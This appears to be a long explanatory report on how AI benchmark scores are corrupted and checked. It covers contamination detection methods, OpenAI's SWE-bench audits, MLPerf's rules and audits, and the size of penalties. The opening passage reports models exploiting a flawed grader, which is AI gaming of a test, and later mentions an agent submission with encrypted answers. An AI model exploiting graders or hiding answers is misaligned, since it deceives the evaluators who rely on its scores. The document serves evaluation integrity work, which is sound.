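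If a warning makes a model solve the tasks honestly, the model's capability score is valid, but its measured cheating rate may be too low to predict what it does when the prompt doesn't mention a test. On a Terminal-Bench task with a known flaw and no planted bait, peralice found that Fable 5.2 exploited the grader about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

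## Detecting contamination from outside the developer

Outsiders who suspect contamination have to infer it, because a model that trained on a test's answers leaves no record like the one left by an agent that searches for them during the test. Their method depends on whether they have access to the training data, the probabilities that the model assigns to text, its weights, or only its answers.

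Outsiders may want to show that test items reached the model (exposure), that this raised its score (inflation), or that the developer meant it to happen (intent). Good evidence of exposure can be useless as evidence of inflation or intent.

### Searching the training data

The standard search looks for n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, that a training document shares with a test item. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, describes a recent version. The team split each test item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage, then looked for a matching run of eight tokens in each training document and extended the match as far as it would go. A document containing a whole item scored higher than one containing only the question, and the team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or more. The report acknowledges that this search misses paraphrased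 or translated items.

A little rewording can defeat a search for matching runs of words. A 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words, and replacing the eighth and sixteenth words changes all of them, though the question may still mean the same thing. A search for 13-word runs, the length used for GPT-3, fails on that question after a single replacement near the middle.

Outsiders can run this kind of search if the developer publishes its training data. If not, they can search the web text that developers commonly use. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of this text in 50 days on one machine and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They took a 50-character string starting at each word of an item and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of these strings appeared in the indexed text.

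In one large collection made for training language models, 27.7% of the MMLU questions checked were contaminated. Newer benchmarks were less contaminated at first, but some of their questions appeared in later web data. GPQA had no contaminated questions in that collection, but had four out of 448 in a web crawl from January 2025. The same crawl contained three of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest.

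The highest figure, 40.1% for the reading test SQuAD, is less alarming than it looks because SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and the search covered only the passages. For most of the dirty items in that collection, however, the question and the correct answer appeared together, as in the benchmark. About 1% were false alarms, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which is short enough to turn up in unrelated dialogue. For a model with secret training data, such a search shows only that the test items were available on the web, since the developer may have filtered them out.

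Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much reworded material ordinary filters miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, meaning items that would teach a model to solve a test item even if the wording is different. They converted texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then had an AI model judge which of the closest matches were duplicates. When they ran published filters on the confirmed pairs, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, and 0.6% for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

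Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. But the definition of a duplicate is broad enough to include training tasks that are more general than the test item. In one pair, both programs flatten a nested list, a routine exercise for beginners. A developer could hardly remove all such material and still teach a model to program, so it is debatable whether such duplicates should count as contamination.

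The same search also showed that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, appeared word for word in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. This was a plain error, and the Olmo team has since fixed it. As with Soofi S, outsiders could find the mistake because the developer had published the data.

Finding an overlap doesn't show how many points it added. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project on translated training data, compared training on filtered and unfiltered versions of its English source documents, and neither version led to consistently higher test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, raised scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, by 10 to 11 points by mixing in reworded test items. They used a rate of four in 10,000, which was their estimate of how common such duplicates are. They had found no duplicates of MuSR in the parts of Olmo's data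 they searched, so their experiment shows how much such contamination could raise a score, but it may not have affected Olmo's actual MuSR score.

Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar items is not a reliable test for contamination either. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites an earlier study that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on coding problems most similar to their training data and those least similar. Problems that appear widely on the web are probably also easier, which would account for part of the gap.

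### Reading the probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities than comparable new text. Membership inference is the attempt to use this difference to tell whether a particular document was in the training data. The simplest version averages the log probabilities of the document's tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

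Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, work badly on language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several attacks on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so they knew which documents had been used in training. In most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues attributed this to the size of the collection, which a model goes through only a few times, and to the close resemblance between documents in the collection and others outside it.

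Some earlier results had looked much better, but mostly because the seen documents were older than the unseen ones and covered different subjects. Braun checked WikiMIA, a widely used test set of this kind, with a classifier that used only the text and never consulted the model under investigation. It separated seen from unseen documents with about 86% accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that most detection methods can fall to near-chance accuracy on models trained to reason step by step.

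Even a better method would have trouble proving that a closed model was contaminated. An accuser has to know how often the method would flag a model that wasn't trained on the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that outsiders can't estimate that rate, because it depends on how the model would have behaved on the text if it hadn't been trained on it, and the accuser doesn't know what else was in the training data.

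The difficulty goes away if the accuser has made a random choice that the developer could not have predicted. For example, a maintainer could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one with the benchmark and keep the rest private. A model that was not trained on the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability of the 1,000. If a model can reproduce a canary string, that is stronger evidence of the same kind.

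The order of a benchmark's items can serve the same purpose, as Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) showed in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. In most benchmarks the order is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order to any other, while one that has read it several times may have learned which item comes after which. The tester joins the items in the published order, records the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence, and repeats this for *m* random shuffles. Then

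p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + *m*).

If the published order is more likely than all 99 shuffles, p = 1/100. If three shuffles are at least as likely as the published order, p = 4/100. For a model that never saw the file, the published order is one of 100 arbitrary orders, so it is the most likely one time in 100. The tester therefore knows the rate of false accusations without knowing anything about the training data.

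Very small p-values require a lot of computation this way, since p = 0.000001 would take 999,999 shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks, compared the score of each block's published order with the average score of its shuffles, and used a t-test to check whether the published order consistently scored higher.

To test the method's sensitivity, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between one and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In a further experiment, it began to detect some sets at two copies, and the threshold was around four.

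Oren and colleagues then tested four open models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions, and they treated that result as borderline. Excluding MMLU, which they handled separately, they had run 28 such tests. If there were no contamination in any of them, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be nearly 3%.

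The test detects only copies of a benchmark file that keep its published order. It misses reworded items, reordered copies, and single questions quoted on forums. It also fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. Oren and colleagues had to set aside 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged models that could not have trained on MMLU. They ask maintainers to shuffle items before publication and say publicly that they have done so, which would take almost no effort and would remove this problem for new benchmarks.

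### Looking inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. These might show whether the model was trained on a test item. To check, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether an item comes from the suspect benchmark or from a set that was not in the model's training data.

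In *Excess Separability* (August 2026), Braun explains that a probe can succeed even if the model remembers nothing, because the probe uses any difference between the seen and unseen sets, including topic, length and style. The fairest published results come from models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, with seen and unseen items from the same benchmarks. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would give 50%. The best probe reached 54.0% for items the model had seen once and 51.9% for items from another benchmark that it had seen twice.

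Braun tried to correct for differences in the text. The corrected method measures how well a probe can separate two groups of unseen items, then subtracts that from the result for the suspect benchmark. It detected nothing in four comparisons with the Pile. On one of the deliberately contaminated models, which had been trained seven times on half of a benchmark's items, one version of the test gave p = 0.0075. But the correction is itself an estimate, and it varied more than the chance variation it was supposed to be measured against. Including that uncertainty raised p to 0.0745, and Braun declined to call the result a detection.

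The probe also failed to detect contamination at 50 copies of the benchmark. The item-order test easily detected the same benchmark at 50 copies, with a p-value too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The probe tests for a general sign of familiarity and the item-order test for a memorized sequence, and only the memorized sequence has been detected so far. Braun leaves open whether models have a detectable sense of familiarity at all, and warns that a developer who wanted to hide contamination could defeat the method.

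### Using only the answers

Outsiders can often see only the answers that the leading closed models give. The obvious approach is to give the model the opening few words of a long, distinctive test question and ask it for the rest. If it completes the question word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, as with canary strings, and a model may also decline to recite the text. Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of probing can't verify that a closed model's training data is free of overlap with the test, so the truthful entry on a disclosure form is often "unknown".

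Outsiders can also compare a model's scores on items written before and after its training data ends. The model can't have trained on the later items, so a sharp drop in its score at that date suggests it had seen the earlier ones. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* applied this method to OpenAI's GPT models, using problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. The models' success rates were related to the problems' release dates and to how often the problems appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper presents this as strong evidence of contamination.

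But newer problems may just be harder. A second model with an earlier cutoff helps to separate difficulty from contamination. Suppose an old model's data ends in January and a new model's in June, and both are tested on problems from spring and autumn. All the problems are too recent to be in the old model's data. It scores 60% on the spring problems and 55% on the autumn ones, so the autumn problems seem to be about five points harder. If the new model scores 75% and 62%, its 13-point drop is eight points more than difficulty would explain.

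*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) included a check of this type in a comparison of 20 models from ten providers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for a related sign in leading models, which is that scores rise on one benchmark after its release but not on others. All these comparisons depend on dates that the developer supplies. A model may also do better on problems from the spring because its training data covered that spring's subjects, even if the data included none of the test items.

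### Matched twins

To avoid the problem of dates, evaluators can use a matched twin, a second set of items built the same way as a public benchmark but kept private. If the two sets are equally hard, an uncontaminated model should do equally well on both.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and each set has 1,000 items. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.018,

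or 1.8 percentage points. If the model scores six points higher on the public set, the gap is about 3.4 standard errors (z ≈ 3.4). Chance would produce a gap that large in the public set's favor about four times in 10,000. With only 100 items in each set, the standard error would be 5.7 points and the same gap would mean little. Testing many models also needs care. A maintainer who checks 200 clean models and flags every result with p below 0.01 should expect to flag two of them.

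Even when chance is ruled out, the gap may have causes other than contamination. The twin may be harder, or its answer key may contain more errors. Recht and colleagues' remake of the ImageNet test shows how hard it is to repeat a data collection process exactly. Braun adds that a model may have adapted to the public benchmark's style and format without memorizing any items, and that the gap alone isn't enough to tell adaptation from memorization.

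The best-known twin is GSM1k, which Scale AI made in 2024 to check GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. Other people solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the problems to GSM8K's in number of steps and size of answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

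The team tested the match in several ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the odd one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new ones were not noticeably harder.
- Two old models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, the benchmark it was written to match. For test sets of this size, an eight-point gap is at least four standard errors. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, which is more convincing than one bad result. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps (the squared rank correlation was 0.36), as they would if they had partly memorized it. The leading models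 of the time had almost no gap.

The leading models may still have seen GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the data for its largest model alone. They suspected that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If so, in the formula *c*(*m* − *p*) for the effect of leaked items on a score, the chance of solving an unseen item (*p*) is close to the chance of solving a leaked one (*m*), and even a large leak adds little. A twin therefore measures how much leaked items inflate a score, and provides only indirect evidence of whether a model has seen them.

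Comparing a benchmark with a twin may also underestimate inflation. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves, so the other half was in effect a twin.

| Benchmark and training material | Gain on the half used in training | Gain on the other half | Gap a twin would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact or reworded copies | About 20 points | About 20 points | About 0 |
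| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points | 5 points |
| MBPP, exact copies | 17 points | 9 points | 8 points |
| MBPP, reworded copies | 2 points | 7 points | −5 points |

In the MuSR experiment, a twin would have missed the whole effect, and in the last one it would have shown an effect in the wrong direction. The model had learned to handle that type of question, and this skill carried over to unseen items of the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. A twin written later by other people might share fewer of the benchmark's conventions and so reveal more, but a closer match hides more of this effect. Tests of the same ability in another format are a useful supplement.

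GSM1k is now outdated because school arithmetic no longer challenges the leading models. Its makers also promised to publish it by June 2025, and a matched benchmark can leak like any other once it is published. Newer comparisons follow the same principle, including ARC Prize's matched public and semi-private sets and Yang and colleagues' pairs of similar bugs.

Braun says that most benchmarks still have no matching set of unreleased items, and recommends creating one before release. A maintainer can set aside a random share of the items, so that the two sets differ only by chance. This costs much less than commissioning new items years later and having to defend the claim that they match the originals.

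### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI, a developer, carried out the most prominent recent investigation of a benchmark. It had created the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500 of them. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or to the unsolved tasks. In February 2026 it published its findings and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

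It examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details that the task description did not mention. One task's tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gave the function another name failed.
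- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that OpenAI had picked out as hard for its model. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass any of these 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, which the best models had nearly reached.

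Faulty tests of this kind lower the scores of models that have not seen the answers. They also increase the advantage that contamination gives, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name or setting missing from the description. OpenAI first noticed contamination this way, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the web software involved, had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1.

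If memory explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Some may have been good guesses, since a model can sometimes infer a name from the surrounding code.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more broadly by using GPT-5 to prompt other models for memorized details. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit these details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change its approach after each turn. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not disclosed too much. People reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

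All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2-Chat gave the fix for a Django login bug after seeing part of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix changed and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the corrected code and details of the description.

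This is good evidence that the models had seen the material, but not that they had seen the benchmark. The tasks come from public software projects, and OpenAI notes that many developers train on those. The comment Claude quoted was in the code until the fix deleted it, so any copy of the project from before the fix would have contained it. Later copies of Django contain the two Django fixes. Even the task ID Gemini received is just the project's name and the number of the change on GitHub. Keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented any of this, which makes it derivative contamination in Angulo and colleagues' scheme.

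To show that the benchmark's own files had leaked, OpenAI would have needed a comparison, such as asking the same questions about similar bugs that weren't in any benchmark. It reported none. It also didn't say how many tasks were contaminated for each model, and Ganhotra points out that it didn't publish its labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the scores with the suspect tasks removed.

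### The recommended replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The same probing had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model had produced a complete fix word for word.

The advice lasted until July 2026, five months later, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers checked each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more may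 be broken.

Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behavior, which lowers scores. Other tests checked too little, which raises scores because incomplete solutions can pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI wrote, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro".

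Models can evidently pass some broken tasks. If they failed all of them, no model could score much above 70%, but the best score was 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least about a third of them. Weak tests explain some of those passes. Memorization may explain others, and developers have acknowledged the possibility. According to Ganhotra, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a note to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score saying that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its own screening had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. The July audit examined faulty tasks and did not try to measure contamination.

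Neither audit shows that a developer broke a rule. The people who built the benchmarks introduced the faults in SWE-Bench Pro and the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified. Training on public code is ordinary practice, and a request not to train on benchmark files does not cover Django. A developer may also have trained on the benchmark files, but the February evidence would look the same whether or not it had. That evidence would not justify penalizing anyone, but it did justify retiring the benchmark, because a score that mixes skill with memory is a poor guide to skill, regardless of where the memory came from.

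### What the evidence can prove

| Method | Access | Exposure | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Training data | Proves it for copied items, misses most reworded ones | Not measured |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Weak evidence at best | Not measured |
| Item-order test | Token probabilities | Near proof if the file was in the data several times in its published order | Not measured |
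| Activation probe | Weights | No reliable detection so far | Not measured |
| Prompting for recall | Answers | Near proof for long, distinctive text, though the source may not be the benchmark | Not measured |
| Scores before and after the cutoff | Answers and the true cutoff date | Suggestive | An estimate, if difficulty is accounted for |
| Matched twin | Answers and a private set | Suggestive | An estimate, possibly too low |

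The strongest evidence that contamination inflated a score is that the model recites the benchmark's items and also does much worse on a new test closely matched to the benchmark. Recitation alone could mean that the model saw the items but gained nothing from them, and a lower score alone could mean that the new test was harder.

A clean result proves much less than a positive one, because passing every check rules out only the leaks those checks can detect. The item-order test missed every test set that appeared once in the training data, and comparison with a twin can miss gains that spread to the whole benchmark.

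None of the methods can establish intent, because a model will reproduce the same test items whether a file entered its training data through careless crawling or deliberate cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how language-model benchmarks are built, considers contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. A very large number of copies would be suspicious, but popular material is also repeated many times on the web. The encrypted answers in OpenBlock's agent were much better evidence of intent than any statistic, and they were discovered because others could inspect the company's submission. For training data, the equivalent evidence is in the developer's files, its internal messages and the memories of its staff.

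## Audits and penalties

An auditor could examine that evidence directly, but only if the developer opened its files. MLPerf shows how far enforcement can go when entrants agree to it. Companies use MLPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons maintains, to compare the speed of AI chips and software. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system produces answers with a trained model.

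### What MLPerf forbids

Two of the bans in MLPerf Inference concern test-specific optimization. Under the April 2019 text of MLCommons' *Inference Rules*, a system "should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks", so a chip may not switch to a special fast mode when it detects the test. The system's software also may not encode any information about the content of the input data, so a program may not store the answers for expected test images.

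A third rule is "Results that cannot be replicated are not valid results." This puts the burden of proof on the company. If a rerun comes out slower, the result can be rejected without anyone having to show that the company cheated.

In the closed division, the stricter of the two main categories, entrants must also use the model MLCommons supplies and may not retrain it. The open division allows other models, but entrants must document their changes.

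### One submission from upload to audit

Suppose a chip maker enters the closed division with an image-recognition task. MLCommons supplies the model, the images, a script that checks accuracy, and a load generator, which is a program that sends the images and times the answers. The company writes only the code that connects its hardware to the load generator, so it doesn't control the timing.

The company runs the task in two modes. The accuracy run covers every image and records the answers. The speed run normally doesn't record them, because recording would slow the system down. A dishonest system could therefore answer properly in the first run and return nonsense very quickly in the second. MLPerf's compliance tests look for this and for two other tricks:

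- One test records a random sample of answers during the speed run and compares them with the accuracy run.
- Another compares the system's speed on images that are all different with its speed on repeated images. A system that stores its earlier answers will be much faster on the repeats.
- A third changes the random seed that determines which images the load generator sends, to expose a system that the company has tuned to the official sequence.

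Under the submission rules that MLCommons had in place in May 2024, a company had to explain any problem a test found. The number of required tests varied by task, with three for the older image-recognition model ResNet-50, one for the language model Llama 2 70B, and none for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

The company then runs an automatic checker on its files and uploads them with its run logs, as MLCommons' *Submission Generation* describes. It must also disclose its code. For a product already on sale, others must be able to obtain all the important software. For an unreleased or experimental system, the company can keep some software private and identify it by a checksum, a short fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed but not what the file does.

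Review takes three weeks, and MLCommons publishes the results in the fourth. During the review, entrants can read each other's code and results, but the public cannot. Each entrant must review at least one other submission. Objections are due by the end of the first week and must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The accused company can accept the objection and fix the code, or contest it before a committee on which every entrant, including the accused, has one vote. If the committee upholds the objection and then rejects the company's fix, it can ask the company to move the result to the open division or withdraw it.

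Competitors have the expertise to find violations and a motive to look for them, but they have less reason to object to a trick they all use.

An audit goes further than this review. According to Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (2022), the auditor first signs a confidentiality agreement. The auditor then logs in to the company's machine remotely, or watches a shared screen and tells the company what to type. This takes between four hours and several days. The auditor confirms that the hardware and software match the submission, then chooses some of the tasks and reruns them. By convention, a difference of more than 2% from the submitted result counts as material.

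The auditor can also ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that runs the model will then give worse answers at about the same speed, while one that replays stored answers will remain accurate. To rule out tuning for a single model, the company has to show that its speed-ups also work on other models or on altered versions of the same one.

These audits cover only systems that customers can already buy or rent. A company that enters an unreleased system must enter it again once it is available. If the company doesn't, or if the new result is slower by more than the usual noise, MLCommons marks the original result invalid.

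The code becomes public along with the results, so outsiders can try to reproduce them. Some companies help. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*, for example, includes a September 2025 guide to reproducing the company's submission to Inference v5.1. Any MLCommons member can challenge a published result by claiming that the submission broke the rules and that fixing it would reduce performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the challenge, and if they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest.

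If a company gains 4% by breaking a rule, the gain is below the 5% threshold, so the result will probably stand if no competitor objects during the review.

### How often results change

In the first Inference round, in 2019, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results. MLPerf published 166 of those results, so about 8% dropped out. The problems included missed accuracy targets and misread rules, so the 8% is not a rate of cheating. Automatic checks caught many of the problems, and the rest needed only about three engineers.

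MLCommons also sometimes modifies or invalidates results after publication and records the changes in a log, according to its *MLPerf Inference* and *MLPerf Training* pages. Neither page gives an overall rate for these changes.

Even accurate results can mislead if companies choose which ones to advertise. When MLCommons published the MLPerf Inference v6.0 results in April 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top spots. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026), the results were only partly comparable because the three companies used different systems, models and scenarios. MLPerf's rules require entrants to report each speed correctly but let them choose which tasks to enter.

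### Why a training history is harder to audit

An MLPerf auditor checks whether a machine can still do what the company reported, while an auditor looking for contamination has to find out what happened during months of completed training. Repeating the training would require all the original data and a large share of the company's hardware for months, and the second model would still differ somewhat by chance. Even a close match would show only that the disclosed data can produce such a model, and the developer might still have used other data.

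MLPerf Training involves repeated training runs, but MLCommons specifies the data and the target quality, and entrants in the closed division use the same model. Even with these controls, results averaged over several runs vary by roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others.

An auditor of a language model can search the training data the developer hands over, but may not notice if a folder is missing. Storage records, internal messages and interviews with staff could reveal the gap. That investigation would take far longer than an MLPerf audit, and its success would depend on how complete the records were.

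A maintainer can check a score by rerunning the test, as Terminal-Bench did after OpenBlock changed the time limits. A rerun can expose invented scores and undeclared changes to the harness. It can also correct for selective reporting. If a developer runs an agent ten times and submits the best score, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the submitted score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The maintainer can't prove that the developer picked the best run, because about one in 16 honest developers would score that far above their average on a single run. But it can correct the score without proof by publishing the average of its own runs.

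Rerunning the same items does nothing about contamination, because a model that has memorized the answers will give them again.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer would gain *G* from cheating. Let *a* be the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that the audit detects the breach, and *P* the penalty. Cheating has a negative expected payoff if

*a* × *d* × *P* > *G*.

If the maintainer audits 10% of submissions and detects half the breaches in those, a cheater has a 5% chance of being caught, so the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain to deter cheating.

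| Submissions audited | Breaches detected in an audit | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 × the gain |
| 10% | 90% | 11.1 × the gain |
| 50% | 50% | 4 × the gain |
| 100% | 50% | 2 × the gain |
| 100% | 90% | 1.1 × the gain |

This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If the maintainer can take the gain back, the cheater keeps it 95% of the time in the first example, so the additional penalty still needs to exceed 19 times the gain, instead of 20.

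More frequent or better-aimed audits are more practical than harsher and harsher penalties. MLPerf's peer review assigns at least one competitor to check each submission, which makes *a* close to 1 for violations that show up in the code. A maintainer with a small budget can audit suspicious results more often than other results. If that makes cheaters three times as likely to face an audit as in the first example, the required penalty falls from 20 times the gain to less than 7 times.

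Severe penalties are also dangerous when audit results can be wrong. If 2% of audits of honest developers wrongly find cheating and the maintainer audits one developer in ten, one honest developer in 500 will receive a penalty meant to be 20 times a cheater's gain. Accidental contamination adds to this risk, since the Soofi team could have failed an audit without doing anything dishonest. A maintainer can withdraw an unsound score whatever the reason, but should punish a developer only with good evidence of intent or recklessness.

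### The penalties a maintainer has

**Delisting** removes a score from the leaderboard. At most, this takes away what the cheater gained, so a developer with a 5% chance of being caught still comes out ahead on average. MLPerf's review before publication has the same problem. A company that loses an objection usually just has to fix its code, and it avoids bad publicity because the committee's deliberations are confidential. The review protects readers mainly by catching violations before publication rather than by deterring them.

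**Flags** leave the score up with a warning beside it. Readers then learn that there was a problem, which they might miss if the entry were removed. However, people can copy the score without the warning.

**Bans** deprive a developer of the value of future results. Suppose a benchmark has two rounds a year and an honest entry in each is worth *H* to the developer. A developer banned for one year, as ImageNet requested for Baidu's team, loses 2*H*. Combined with delisting, and with the same 5% chance of being caught, the ban deters cheating only if *H* is more than 9.5 times the gain from cheating. This could be true of a chip maker that relies on MLPerf results every year and is considering a small cheat, but is unlikely for a startup that needs one impressive score to raise money. If the benchmark's items are public, a banned developer can also run the test itself and announce the score.

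**Losing the right to use a name** matters if customers look for that name. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to label any result that MLCommons has not reviewed as "unverified", and forbid comparing MLPerf results with results from other benchmarks. Anyone can report a violation, and the company then has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can also demand a correction, criticize the company publicly or refuse its future submissions. If the company keeps violating the guidelines, MLCommons can permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

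The guidelines still let companies use the name to report their scores accurately, and trademark law in many countries would allow this anyway. MLCommons can protect the word "verified" much more easily than it can stop a company from mentioning a test it ran.

**Publicity** can do far more harm to a developer than the other penalties, and it works even against one that never agreed to any rules. Baidu's team leader lost his job after ImageNet published its findings, and Meta still faced criticism over Llama 4 the following year. But the harm depends on how much the press covers the case, and a false accusation can hurt an honest developer just as badly. ImageNet handled this well by publishing the number of accounts and submissions, which it could prove from its own records.

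All of these penalties also weaken with time, since a language-model developer may have released a newer model before anyone notices the breach.

### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

Ganhotra proposes a remedy that doesn't require inspectors. In the same November 2026 article, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, he argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard score without an audit trail. The trail would include:

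- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed;
- requirements that the tests assume but the task descriptions don't mention;
- the steps taken to limit leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

He would apply this to developers' internal benchmarks too. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't disclose how it had built or checked the benchmark, so outsiders can't tell what the extra 4.6 points mean.

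The second score could show how much flawed tasks affect the overall score. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a model solves 400 tasks, including 20 of the flawed ones. Its overall score is 80%, but it has solved 380 of the other 418 tasks, or 91%, so the flawed tasks are lowering its overall score. The 20 passes on flawed tasks are also worth investigating as possible signs of memorization.

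The 91% figure would have its own bias, because OpenAI looked for flaws only among hard tasks, so removing some of them also makes the benchmark easier. Calculating the figure would require task labels that OpenAI has not published.

Most of the items on this list describe the benchmark. They would help a buyer who trusts the developer but doesn't know that the tests are faulty. They would do much less to expose a dishonest developer, because they don't include its training data, the number of versions it tried or the complete logs of its runs. A maintainer could require all three, but would still have to take the developer's word that the training data and the version count were complete.

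Even unchecked disclosures have some value, because they require a developer to make specific statements. A developer whose model trained on the test can truthfully say "Our model scored 80%." But if the developer says "We searched all our training data for these items and removed every match" without having run the search, that statement is false, and a false statement can have legal consequences.

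### Whether the law reaches a false score

Contract law applies only to people who have accepted the terms. A maintainer can require entrants to sign an agreement that forbids training on the test and sets penalties for doing so. Without such terms, it may have trouble recovering much money, since a maintainer that gives its benchmark away loses little when someone cheats. A customer would have a stronger claim if the seller had guaranteed the score in the purchase contract.

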